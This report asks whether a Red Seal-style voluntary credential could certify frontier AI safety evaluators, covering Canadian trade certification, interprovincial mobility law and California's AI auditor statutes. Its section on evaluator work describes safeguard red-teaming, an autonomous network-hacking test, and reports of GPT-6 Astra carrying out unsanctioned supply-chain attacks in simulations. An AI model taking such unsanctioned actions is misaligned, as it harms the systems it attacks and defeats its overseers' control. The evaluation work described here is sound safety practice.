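# Could a voluntary credential modelled on Canada's Red Seal certify frontier AI safety evaluators across jurisdictions?

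## The Red Seal and the work of AI safety evaluators

The Red Seal is a Canadian endorsement for people in the skilled trades. A province or territory certifies a worker, such as an electrician, cook or welder, and adds the seal to the certificate if the worker has passed a national exam. Employers elsewhere in Canada then have some idea of what the holder knows.

AI safety evaluators report on the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They test the models or check developers' safety claims about them. Evaluators work for government institutes, nonprofits and private firms in several countries. A government that wants to rely on a report from abroad has no common standard for judging the competence of the people who wrote it. A voluntary credential modelled on the Red Seal might provide one. How far that approach carries over depends on what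 the Red Seal is and on what evaluators do in practice.

### Licence, certification, endorsement, accreditation

A licence is legal permission to do work that is illegal without it. Someone who drives a city bus without the right licence breaks the law, even if they drive well. Certification is weaker. It is a formal finding that a person meets a stated standard, whether or not the law requires that finding. A first-aid certificate shows that its holder passed a course, but anyone may bandage a knee without one.

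An endorsement is a mark that an authority adds to an existing certificate to show that the holder also meets a further standard. Many American high schools, for example, put a "seal of biliteracy" on the diploma of a pupil who has shown command of a second language. Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to test, inspect, audit or certify. A hospital laboratory can be accredited for its blood tests, but a technician who works there can hold only a certificate.

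Canadians call the provincial or territorial trade certificate a certificate of qualification. It is always a certification, and in some trades and provinces it is also a licence.

### How the Red Seal arose and who runs it

Canada's provinces and territories are responsible for apprenticeship and trade certification, and after the Second World War each had its own arrangements. The first National Conference on Apprenticeship in Trades and Industries met in Ottawa in 1952. According to the Red Seal Program's official site, participants wanted the provinces and territories to ask the federal government to help their apprenticeship officials prepare standards for the trades. The programme began in 1959. Much of the groundwork consisted of describing what workers did. The Red Seal Program's *History of Red Seal Standards* says the standards aim to group the tasks in each trade and identify those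 that workers perform in every province and territory.

The Canadian Council of Directors of Apprenticeship (CCDA) is responsible for the programme. Its members are the officials in charge of apprenticeship in each province and territory, plus two from the federal government. The council has no legal powers of its own, and any powers its members have come from the statutes of their home provinces. The federal department Employment and Social Development Canada pays for a secretariat. The provinces and territories run the exams, issue the certificates and put the seal on them. An employer who doubts a worker's seal has to ask the provincial or territorial authority that issued it.

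Provinces and territories have together designated more than 300 trades for training and certification, most of which have no Red Seal. Statistics Canada's *New registrations, certifications and pathway indicators of registered apprentices in Canada, 2024* (2025) counts 54 trades with common Red Seal standards. These trades have about 80 per cent of the country's apprentices, according to the Red Seal Program's *Trades in Canada*. The number of Red Seal trades may fall. Skilled Trades Ontario's *CCDA Initiates Review of Five Red Seal Trades* announces a two-year review of appliance service technicians, tilesetters and three kinds of heavy equipment operator, because too few people across the country take part. Work on new standards and exams for those trades stops during the review.

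Most people reach the seal through an apprenticeship. They register with the province, work under supervision, attend technical training and sit one or more exams. Programmes usually last four years but range from one to five. Statistics Canada found that, of the apprentices whose programmes were scheduled to end in 2024, 19.9 per cent had earned their certificate on time, 49.2 per cent were still registered and 30.9 per cent had left.

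People with long experience in a trade can also earn certification without an apprenticeship. Canadians call them trade qualifiers or challengers, and the province certifies them after assessing their skills, usually by an exam. Some workers add the seal years later. *Holders of a Certification of Qualification*, from British Columbia's trades authority, SkilledTradesBC, explains that a person who earned a provincial certificate before the trade joined the Red Seal program may apply to write the Red Seal exam, with no fee for the first two attempts. If a credential for AI evaluators were created, its first holders would probably qualify through past work, as challengers do, because AI evaluation has no registered apprenticeship.

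### Compulsory and voluntary trades

It is tempting to picture the Red Seal as a stamp on a licence. Quite often there is no licence under it.

Each province decides which trades are compulsory, meaning open only to certified people and registered apprentices. In a voluntary trade, anyone may do the work, and the certificate is only evidence of skill. The compulsory lists differ between provinces. *Which trades are regulated in Ontario?*, a guide for newcomers, lists plumber as compulsory. SkilledTradesBC's *Skilled Trades Certification* lists seven compulsory trades, which include steamfitter and gasfitter but not plumber. According to CWB Group's *What is a Red Seal trade qualification?*, a welder needs certification or a registered apprenticeship in Alberta but needs neither in Nova Scotia.

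According to the Ellis Chart, the official table of trades, nine provinces certify agricultural equipment technicians and offer them the Red Seal, but none makes the trade compulsory. Appliance service technicians can get the seal in nine provinces and territories, but only Alberta requires them to be certified or apprenticed. So a seal can exist where the law leaves the work open to everybody, and the lack of a licence for AI evaluators does not by itself invalidate the comparison. In every one of these trades, however, a public authority with a legal mandate assesses and certifies workers before they receive the seal.

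According to the Red Seal Program, the seal also shows only that the holder passed the exam for the trade, not that any province has certified that person to practise. In Quebec's construction industry, a worker who arrives with a Red Seal has their skills recognised but must still get permission to work on a building site by applying for a competency certificate from the Commission de la construction du Québec (CCQ), which regulates construction trades there. CCQ's *Red Seal* lists the requirements as application forms, a $100 fee and proof of a safety course.

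Most tradespeople do not notice the distinction between the provincial certificate and the Red Seal endorsement, because most provinces and territories use the Red Seal exam as their own final exam in the trades concerned. A candidate who passes this one exam completes the provincial certificate and earns the endorsement. A province that adopts the shared exam also does not have to write its own.

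Quebec is the usual exception, though it may no longer be one. Dalton (2011), in *CCDA to promote Red Seal, but will Quebec play ball?*, reported that the province had taken part since 1971 but certified its workers on its own exam. At the time, the CCDA was considering whether to let Quebec issue the seal based on its own methods. An independent firm had examined the bricklayer and electrician trades and judged Quebec's assessment process equivalent. A comparison of the exams themselves was due next.

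Quebec almost certainly still uses its own exam, separate from the Red Seal exam, though the last plain statement of this is from 2011. The Government of Québec's *Facilitating Interprovincial Mobility Through the Red Seal Program* (February 2025) describes the Red Seal exam as a further step, with its own application, for people who already hold a Quebec certificate. The CCQ's *Qualification Examination* gives a three-hour limit for the CCQ's test, while Red Seal candidates get four hours. The government page adds that workers in regulated trades may move with or without the seal under the Canadian Free Trade Agreement, but recommends the seal because it makes recognition easier.

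Quebec's position is relevant to an international credential because it shows that a jurisdiction can keep its own exam, stay in the programme for half a century and offer the shared exam as an optional extra to people who plan to leave.

### What AI safety evaluators do

The work falls roughly into four kinds, and the skills they need overlap only in part.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. They usually cover dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. In a typical example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private evaluator Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for the older one, and 39 per cent on the hard challenges,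 up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" class.

Safeguard tests examine the refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring meant to prevent people from misusing a capable model. The tester poses as a misuser and tries to get prohibited help. One engagement can include both kinds of test, as the UK AI Security Institute's work on an earlier OpenAI model did, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

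A third kind of test looks for misaligned behaviour, in which a model does harmful things nobody asked for or hides what it is doing. The evaluator gives the model an ordinary task in a realistic situation and watches what it does. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute has also published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's own routine cyber tests, so evaluators sometimes encounter this problem when testing for something else.

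In an audit of company practice, the auditor examines the developer, comparing what it has promised, for instance in a published safety framework, with internal records, test results and staff interviews. A person could do this well without being able to build a simulated network, and the reverse is at least as likely.

Developers do a great deal of testing in-house. Testing by an outside organisation is usually called third-party assessment. The best-known public body is the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023, and by its own count in its trends report, it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Canada, Japan and Singapore have their own institutes. Outside government, the most often mentioned organisations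 are METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour. Irregular works mainly on security.

### One engagement: the Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of hacking capability that shows evaluators' work in unusual detail. The test used a cyber range, which the institute describes as a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts build and a model has to work through alone.

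In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute reported that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The builders of that range had deliberately included a weak route, whereas the new range, Zero Energy, had no such route. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the aim is to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way in by themselves, in a network whose security design experts have reviewed.

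The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started from a machine connected to the network, without login credentials. Their one goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they were given no hints about how to do it. The evaluators counted how many runs succeeded, and recorded how long each took and what it cost.

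| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run, which was the one reported in headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the work on the model to 10–13 November, before OpenAI released it.

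A router in the simulated network had a wrong setting that let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, but they had in effect skipped the first stage of the attack. The institute disclosed the mistake and described the starting point as "assumed compromise", as though an intruder already had a foothold.

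The faulty router setting weakens any claim that the models can break in from outside, but mostly doesn't affect the claim that they can take over a well-defended network once they are in it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, presumably had the benefit of the same error and still failed, so the error alone was not enough to take over the network. Interpreting the result this way requires knowing how real intrusions unfold. A less experienced team might have thrown the runs away or never noticed the setting. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that the next version of the range will test an outside start and an inside start separately.

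Other choices mattered as much but drew less attention. The evaluators switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring what a model can do. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out, the scores therefore do not describe the models as the public gets them. When an infrastructure fault cut short one GPT-6 Astra run, the institute chose to exclude the run rather than score it as a failure, and disclosed the exclusion. One of the network's Windows protections did not work well inside the simulation, so the builders turned it off. No security team was watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the models could have escaped notice in a real company.

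These details bear on the most consequential judgement in the exercise. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results support that rating for both Astra models, which meant treating the network as hardened even though it had no defenders and lacked one of its standard protections. That seems reasonable, given the expert review and the absence of a planted route, but another competent evaluator could dispute it, and OpenAI's wording does not settle the matter.

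The institute also reported that the models had done original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The scores do not show this, so someone had to find the interesting parts of the runs and recognise that the methods were original. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

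Evaluators also have to interpret failures. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reported the evaluators' warning that their results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Solving a range proves that a model can do at least that much, but failure proves little about its limits. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

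Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The institute had expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. The institute cannot say how much harder it was than the April range. Thesis9 notes that the institute has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence of a slowdown, so whoever builds the next range will have to guess how many months it will stay useful.

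## Why a trade certificate is valid in other provinces

Certification is voluntary for plumbers in British Columbia and compulsory in Ontario. If a certified plumber moves from Vancouver to Toronto, a trade agreement between Canada's governments requires Ontario to certify them without another exam, whether or not their certificate carries a Red Seal. The seal helps mainly by giving officials and employers a reason to trust the certificate, though its effects are harder to measure. A private body could introduce a similar seal for AI safety evaluators now, but only governments could create a legal duty to recognize it.

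### Whom a province must recognise

The Canadian Free Trade Agreement (CFTA) took effect in July 2017 and binds the federal government, the provinces and the territories. Its main rule on labour mobility is Article 705(1), in Chapter 7. Once a regulatory authority in one province has certified a worker for an occupation, every other government that regulates the occupation must certify that worker on application, without first requiring "material additional training, experience, examinations, or assessments".

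The rule applies only to people who hold a certificate in an occupation that the receiving government regulates. Apprentices have no right to recognition, and neither does someone with twenty years' experience but no certificate. The *FAQ for Regulatory Authorities* (2026) on workersmobility.ca, the governments' labour mobility website, gives actors and university lecturers as examples of people outside the agreement.

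"Regulated" is a broader term here than "compulsory". workersmobility.ca's *More Opportunities for Certified Workers to Work Anywhere in Canada*, a leaflet for workers, defines a regulated occupation as a profession or skilled trade governed by an act or regulations and overseen by a regulatory authority. A voluntary trade with a statutory certificate fits that definition, which is why the plumber from Vancouver can benefit. Chapter 7 also covers occupations where the law restricts who may use the title but not who may do the work.

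A trade certificate from one province is valid in the others, wherever the worker trained. If Alberta certifies a welder who learned the trade in Poland, no other province may reassess them. Each province or territory therefore relies on the judgement of the twelve others, and one lax authority could let poorly qualified people into a trade across the country.

AI safety evaluators are currently in the same position as the actors and lecturers. If a professional society in Montreal began certifying them, Ontario would have no duty to accept its certificates. Governments must ensure that non-governmental bodies exercising authority delegated by law follow Chapter 7, but they need only "seek" compliance from the rest. A province could change this by creating a certificate for evaluators by law, even a voluntary one, but other provinces would not have to accept it until they regulated the occupation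 too.

### What the receiving province may still ask for

Ontario can ask the plumber for quite a lot of paperwork. Article 705 now contains a closed list of requirements:

- identity documents, contact details, fees, consent to share information and a declaration that the application is accurate;
- proof of certification and good standing from every province where the worker is certified, with details of any restrictions on their practice;
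- insurance or a financial guarantee such as a bond;
- evidence of good character, including police checks and disciplinary records;
- knowledge specific to the province, which for some occupations means a short exam on local law.

A province can impose further requirements if its minister at the Forum of Labour Market Ministers, which oversees the chapter, approves them and the province notifies the Forum. Even these requirements cannot amount to material retraining or re-examination.

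An authority has more freedom when the applicant's case is unusual. It can refuse or restrict a worker to protect the public if complaints, discipline or criminal proceedings elsewhere cast doubt on their competence or conduct. It can test their English or French if no earlier authority did. If the worker's certificate limits what they may do, the authority can put the same limit on the new one, or refuse the application if it has no certificate with that limit. It can also require retraining or an exam if the worker has not practised for a specified period. In all these cases, it cannot treat newcomers more harshly than its own workers.

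The rule on lapsed practice would matter more in AI evaluation than in plumbing. Someone who stopped testing models in March 2026 would have missed the AI Security Institute's results on both the April range and Zero Energy. A credential for evaluators would therefore need a much shorter "specified period" than most trades use.

The authority must decide within 30 days and tell the worker the result. The 30 days start only when it has a complete application, so a slow reply from the worker's home province can still cause a long wait. A province can also skip the procedure and let people work with their home certificate. According to workersmobility.ca, some provinces do this even for compulsory trades, and the worker applies directly to an employer.

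### When a province may demand more

If a province believes that workers from another province lack a skill they need, Article 707 allows it to require extra training or exams. The requirement must have a legitimate aim, restrict mobility no more than necessary, and not be disguised protectionism. workersmobility.ca's *Additional Requirements to Achieve a Legitimate Objective for Labour Mobility* lists the permitted aims, including public safety, consumer protection, health and the environment.

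A province that wants to impose an extra requirement on workers certified elsewhere must show that it is justified, and a difference in training or exams alone is not enough. Suppose that plumbers in one province also install gas lines, while plumbers in the next do not. The first province could use this difference in scope to show that plumbers from the second lack a critical skill. It could then require a course on gas lines, but probably not a second plumbing exam. The province must send the Forum its justification and say how long it expects the measure to last, and the Forum publishes a list of such measures.

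According to workersmobility.ca, very few occupations have extra requirements of this kind. But Canadian Manufacturers & Exporters, an industry association, told a parliamentary committee in evidence published by the Government of Canada that gaps remain for trades and professions with province-specific exams or practical assessments. It fears that these gaps will keep large parts of the economy from benefiting from reform. Both accounts can be true, because a few occupations can employ many people.

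A worker who thinks a province has broken the rules usually starts with the authority's own appeal process and the labour mobility coordinator in the province that certified them. Governments and individuals can also bring cases under the Canadian Free Trade Agreement. The *CFTA Consolidated Text* (2025) requires governments to consult first, and after 120 days the complaining government can request a panel, normally of three people. The province that issued the certificate may bring the case even if the worker lives elsewhere, so long as the worker has suffered an economic loss. The maximum penalty for the larger governments is $10 million.

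As of January 2026, panels had made only two rulings on labour mobility. According to the governments' own summary, both confirmed that workers' mobility rights come first and that a province must justify any exception. There may be so few cases because provinces mostly comply, or because a plumber who needs work this month has little interest in a dispute that takes at least four months to reach a panel.

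### How the Red Seal paragraph disappeared

Until 2026, a separate paragraph in Article 705 required each government to recognise a worker with "a jurisdictional certification bearing the Red Seal endorsement" as qualified to practise the trade. The paragraph was in the original 2017 agreement and was still in the consolidated text of April 2025. In the current text, the seal appears only in Article 706, on common standards.

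| | 2017 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Certified workers in general | Certification on application, without material retesting | The same, with a note that "occupation" includes a skilled trade |
| Red Seal holders | A separate duty to recognise them as qualified | No separate duty |
| What an authority may ask for | An open list of examples | A closed list |
| Time limit | "Expeditious certification" | A decision within 30 days of a complete application |
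| Data | No duty to publish figures on applications | Yearly figures on applications, processing times and outcomes |

The Fourth Protocol of Amendment almost certainly removed the paragraph. The current text names that protocol when it gives the territories two extra years to begin publishing data. The Committee on Internal Trade's *Communiqué* (2026) from March described the changes to the labour mobility rules as still under negotiation, with a target of June. The committee's *Communiqué* (2026) of 27 August announced that ministers had ratified the changes, including the 30-day limit. The committee's statement of 4 December lists the updated chapter's entry into force among the achievements of 2026, so the change took effect between 27 August and 4 December.

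Quebec took no position at the August meeting because it was in an election period. Amendments normally need every government's agreement, according to remarks on openparliament.ca about the CFTA and its predecessor, the Agreement on Internal Trade. Quebec has evidently accepted this amendment, since its government defended the new 30-day limit in December.

Red Seal holders probably lost very little from the amendment. The old paragraph was slightly broader than the general rule, because it applied without an application and whether or not the receiving province regulated the trade. But a province that does not regulate a trade has no certificate to withhold. The exceptions for discipline, lapsed practice and legitimate objectives already applied to certificates with a Red Seal. Before the amendment, guidance for workers on workersmobility.ca already stated that they did not need the endorsement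 to move, because provinces had to accept certificates of qualification with or without it wherever the trade had the same scope of practice.

Even under the old paragraph, the duty applied to a provincial certificate that bore the seal, so the seal alone would have given its holder no rights. A Red Seal for AI evaluators would likewise give its holders no rights if no government issued a certificate for the work.

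### The move towards automatic recognition

Under Article 705, a worker still needs a second certificate, but Canadian governments have started to accept the first one as sufficient.

According to the Government of Canada's *The Free Trade and Labour Mobility in Canada Act Regulations* (2025), federal requirements stay in force, but a business that meets a comparable provincial requirement counts as having met the federal one. Workers with provincial authorisation can obtain the corresponding federal licence.

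Ontario has applied a similar idea to people arriving from other provinces. Under its "deemed certification" regulation, in force since 1 January 2026, certain workers can start within 10 days of applying, once the Ontario regulator has confirmed their credentials (Mondaq, *Ontario introduces legislative changes to increase interprovincial mobility for regulated professionals*, 2025). The regulation covers more than 50 regulatory authorities and 300 certifications, and electricians are among the workers who benefit (Government of Ontario, *Ontario Continuing to Protect Workers and Unlock Free Trade Within Canada*). British Columbia passed its own Trade Recognition Act in February 2026 (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

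Ministers now want a common model for such laws. The Committee on Internal Trade's *Communiqué* (2026) of 4 December reports that they had "substantively concluded" negotiations on an agreement in principle, which would cover model legislation on mutual recognition for goods, services and labour mobility. The governments that support it have reached, or aim to reach, a 10-business-day standard for recognising workers' credentials. They have not yet finalised the text, and a model law would have no effect in a province until that province implemented it.

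Quebec will not join if the agreement provides for drafting model legislation. It also rejects the 10-day standard, saying that no one has clearly shown a problem that justifies it and that it would be hard to implement. Quebec believes 30 days balances mobility, public protection and its French-language requirements. A government can therefore support mobility in principle but reject the proposed way of achieving it, even within a country that has long shared trade standards.

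Faster recognition also depends on checking certificates quickly. By August 2026 most provinces and territories had online registries of certified tradespeople, and the rest expected to have theirs within the year. If an authority in Halifax can look up a welder in an Alberta database, it has less need to wait for a letter. AI evaluators could have a registry long before any government agreed to recognise them, and it would be cheap to run because the group is still small.

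### What the seal adds

Nurses, teachers and lawyers have no Red Seal, yet they move between provinces under the same article as plumbers. Recognition therefore does not legally require a common endorsement. An endorsement can still make recognition easier for governments to accept, because a province that must admit everyone certified by twelve other authorities has an interest in what those authorities test.

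Under Article 706, each government may set the occupational standards it thinks appropriate, but all of them agree to reconcile differences "to the extent possible and where practical". They also agree to base their standards on common ones where they can. The article gives the Red Seal's standards as an example and calls the programme a "well-established means" of developing common standards. These commitments are weaker than those in Article 705. A province can keep its own standard without breaking the agreement, but it must still accept workers who trained to another government's.

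A government that plans to create or change a standard must notify the others and let them comment. workersmobility.ca recommends allowing a month for this. The rule also covers occupations that no province has a standard for yet. If Ontario wanted to set the first one for AI safety evaluators, it would have to consult the other governments and develop the standard in a way that helped workers move. Countries now considering who should test frontier models have no such obligation to each other.

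The programme's history is more encouraging for a voluntary credential than the current law. The Red Seal began in 1959, and provinces honoured it for more than three decades before the Agreement on Internal Trade took effect in 1995 and compelled them to. Evaluators who wanted a credential accepted in London, Ottawa and Washington would start from roughly the same position, but with one serious disadvantage. Each Canadian province already certified tradespeople and had an apprenticeship office that could work with its counterparts, and evaluators have no equivalent.

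The shared standards have also helped apprentices, whom Article 705 does not cover. An apprentice who moves halfway through a programme has no certificate to present and may find that the new province teaches the same material in a different year. To reduce this problem, the CCDA has led an effort to harmonise apprenticeship training. Participating provinces agree on a trade's name, total training hours, number of levels and the order of the content, using the Red Seal standard as the reference. The provinces and territories also have a separate protocol on apprentice mobility.

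Two provinces can use the same final exam and still train people so differently that a second-year apprentice cannot move between them, a problem that harmonising the training is meant to address. A shared exam for AI evaluators would likewise provide little information about how someone from a government institute and someone from a private security firm had learned to do the work.

Governments continue to invest in the seal despite its reduced place in the CFTA. At a meeting in Halifax, the Forum of Labour Market Ministers discussed a $6 billion federal initiative to recruit, hire and train up to 100,000 new Red Seal workers by 2030–31. The federal government evidently considers the seal a useful indicator of something about workers, since it set its target in Red Seals. The target doesn't show whether employers pay more for workers who hold one.

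### What comparisons of pay and mobility can show

Researchers can test the seal's effects by comparing tradespeople who have it with those who do not. Statistics Canada can link apprenticeship records to tax files to follow people's earnings and moves for years after certification, but a fair comparison group is hard to find.

Most provinces share the exam, so nearly everyone who now qualifies in those provinces gets the certificate and the seal together. Certified workers without the seal are disproportionately people who qualified in Quebec or before their trade joined the programme. A pay gap between workers with and without the seal would therefore partly reflect age, or wage differences between Quebec and elsewhere.

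Comparing the earnings of Red Seal holders with those of people who never certified does not isolate the value of the seal. Apprentices who finish probably differ from the many who drop out in persistence, ability, family circumstances and the quality of their employers, so some would have earned more than the dropouts even without a certificate. The comparison also combines the value of the seal with the value of the training and, in compulsory trades, the value of being allowed to work at all.

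If Quebec's Red Seal holders move more often than their colleagues, that wouldn't by itself show that the credential helps them move, because many will have taken the exam already intending to leave. Exam pass rates are also hard to compare across provinces. Quebec's candidates are volunteers who already hold a certificate, while candidates in most other provinces include almost everyone who reaches the end of an apprenticeship. A higher pass rate in one province could therefore reflect better training or a different set of candidates.

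A better design would compare candidates who narrowly passed the Red Seal exam with those who narrowly failed. The two groups should be much alike, so a later difference in pay would be due to passing. In most provinces, though, candidates who fail also don't get the provincial certificate, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the seal and the certificate. Quebec is the best place to run this study because candidates who fail the Red Seal exam there keep their Quebec certificate. The results might not apply elsewhere in Canada, where employers see the seal far more often.

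The reporting duty in the amended CFTA will help with some of this. Each government must publish, by occupation, the number of applications from workers certified elsewhere, how long they took and how they ended. These figures should show whether the 30-day limit works, but they need not separate workers with a seal from those without, so they will not show whether the seal works. They will also miss people who move into a voluntary trade and never apply, and people whose new province accepts their home certificate directly.

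The sponsors of an AI evaluator credential should plan how to evaluate it before the first exam. They could record each candidate's experience and employer, keep the scores of those who fail, and check later whether people who passed produce better work. With only a few hundred candidates, comparing those just above and just below the pass mark would give weak evidence, but a blind review of past reports written by passing and failing candidates would still be informative.

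### British Columbia's voluntary period

British Columbia comes closest to a test of the Red Seal without compulsory certification. In 2003 the province ended compulsory certification in the trades and set up a new training authority. It continued to certify tradespeople and award the Red Seal, but a builder could legally hire an electrician who had neither a certificate nor an apprenticeship. In 2021 the government announced it would make certification compulsory again in ten trades. The requirement took effect for the first seven, all electrical or mechanical, in December 2023.

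In British Columbia, the seal survived for two decades on a voluntary basis. Apprentices kept taking the exam after the law stopped requiring them to certify, and their certificates still entitled them to recognition in provinces where the trade was compulsory. This is the most useful Canadian evidence for a credential that no government is likely to require at first, but it doesn't prove that a voluntary seal can survive if no jurisdiction requires certification. Access to compulsory trades in other provinces gave British Columbia's workers an incentive to certify that AI evaluators would not have.

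The effects on certification, pay and quality are much less clear. British Columbia changed its training system when it ended compulsory certification, so either change could have caused a rise or fall in completions after 2003. A construction boom followed, then the financial crisis, and for much of the period Alberta's oil industry drew workers across the border with high wages, so pay in British Columbia's trades would have changed a great deal under any certification rule.

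Quality is even harder to judge, because provincial safety law still required permits and licensed contractors for electrical and gas work. If the wiring in British Columbia's houses stayed sound, inspections and contractor licensing may be the reason. The AI equivalent would be a voluntary credential for individual evaluators alongside legal duties on the firms that employ them, which is more realistic than a credential with no rules around it.

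Building trades unions had campaigned to restore compulsory certification, and non-union contractors had opposed it. The decision to restore it therefore reflects the two groups' political strength as well as any evidence about workmanship, so it does not settle the matter either.

Restoring compulsory certification allows a cleaner comparison than abolishing it did. Researchers could compare certificates, wages and failed inspections in the seven trades that became compulsory in 2023 with those in similar trades that stayed voluntary, such as plumbing. They would need to start measuring in 2021, because some workers will have certified as soon as they heard the rule was coming. They would also have to separate new apprentices from experienced workers who took the exam to keep their jobs. A surge in certificates among experienced workers would mean that more people were certified, but the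 same people would be doing the wiring, probably in the same way as before.

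## Who may evaluate frontier AI under current law

As of December 2026, almost anyone with access to a frontier AI model may evaluate it. No government in North America, the EU or Singapore seems to require individual evaluators to pass an exam or hold a personal certificate. Several governments have begun to register, designate or accredit the businesses that do the work, and from 2029 California will bar unregistered auditors from doing one kind of audit. Because these schemes mostly cover employers, there is no personal certificate yet to which a seal for evaluators could be added.

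### California's register of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 lets California designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a register of AI auditors. From that date, registration will work as a licence, because nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without it.

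California's auditor registration will be unusually easy to get. The statute requires no exam and sets no minimum education or experience. An auditor files a business name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

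California will have a licence that is not evidence of skill. This is the reverse of a voluntary trade in Canada, where workers can earn a certificate that shows their skill but do not need one to work. A seal modelled on Canada's would therefore gain no credibility from the California licence.

The ban also covers only some of the work that might be called auditing. A covered AI audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". California's main frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so checking whether a developer follows its framework is almost certainly a covered AI audit. Giving a model hacking challenges and reporting its score probably isn't, because that tests the model rather than the company's controls.

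Safeguard testing is harder to classify. Suppose a developer's framework relies on filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. A tester who tries to get past those filters is arguably assessing a control that the developer needs in order to comply. The agency can adopt regulations and may have to use them to settle the question, since a tester who guesses wrong would be working illegally.

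An individual can register, because the law defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation. It is less clear whether employees must register themselves. Read literally, the ban applies to any person who conducts an audit. But the law also refers to registered auditors "assigning" individuals to an audit, which suggests that an employee works under her employer's registration.

A registered auditor must ensure that the people on an audit "collectively possess" the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it, including any specialised expertise. This team-wide standard suits work that needs very different skills, but it means the state will not assess any one person's competence.

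A personal credential could still enter the scheme in two ways. The register will list relevant certifications, so a firm could advertise the credential there. More importantly, registered auditors must comply with any further professional standards on competence that the agency adopts, and the agency could probably use this power to recognise a credential without new legislation.

The law sets a precedent for accepting an outside profession's standards in place of California's own rules. Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the rules on reports, independence and team competence if they follow their own professional standards. If the agency thinks an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. However, accountants already had a state licence and a disciplinary board when they got this treatment, and evaluators have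 neither.

### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 offers a second, optional status, that of IVO. An IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and criteria. An auditor can be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, so the agency could in principle designate one individual.

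The statute leaves the difficult part to the agency. When it writes the criteria, it must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of a system or model and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise";
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- stays independent of the company it assesses.

Applicants will also have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The law does not define sufficient expertise, so a state official will have to decide whether five years of penetration testing or a doctorate in machine learning is enough, and whether either helps an evaluator detect deceptive behaviour in a model.

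The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. It must also consider existing standards from professional and standards-setting bodies and, where practicable, align its own criteria with them. If a published competency standard for evaluators existed during 2027, the agency would have good reason to use it, so the sponsors of a credential have a deadline.

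Under the express terms of SB 813, no developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework and gives 1 January as its effective date. A developer does get a modest benefit from an audit, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.

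The law does not make it entirely clear whether organisations such as METR and Irregular, which mostly test models, can register as IVOs. An IVO is a kind of AI auditor, and the law defines AI auditors as those who audit the controls needed for legal compliance. Yet under another clause, an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. The legislature presumably wanted model testers to be eligible, but a tester that does no compliance work would be wise to ask the agency before applying.

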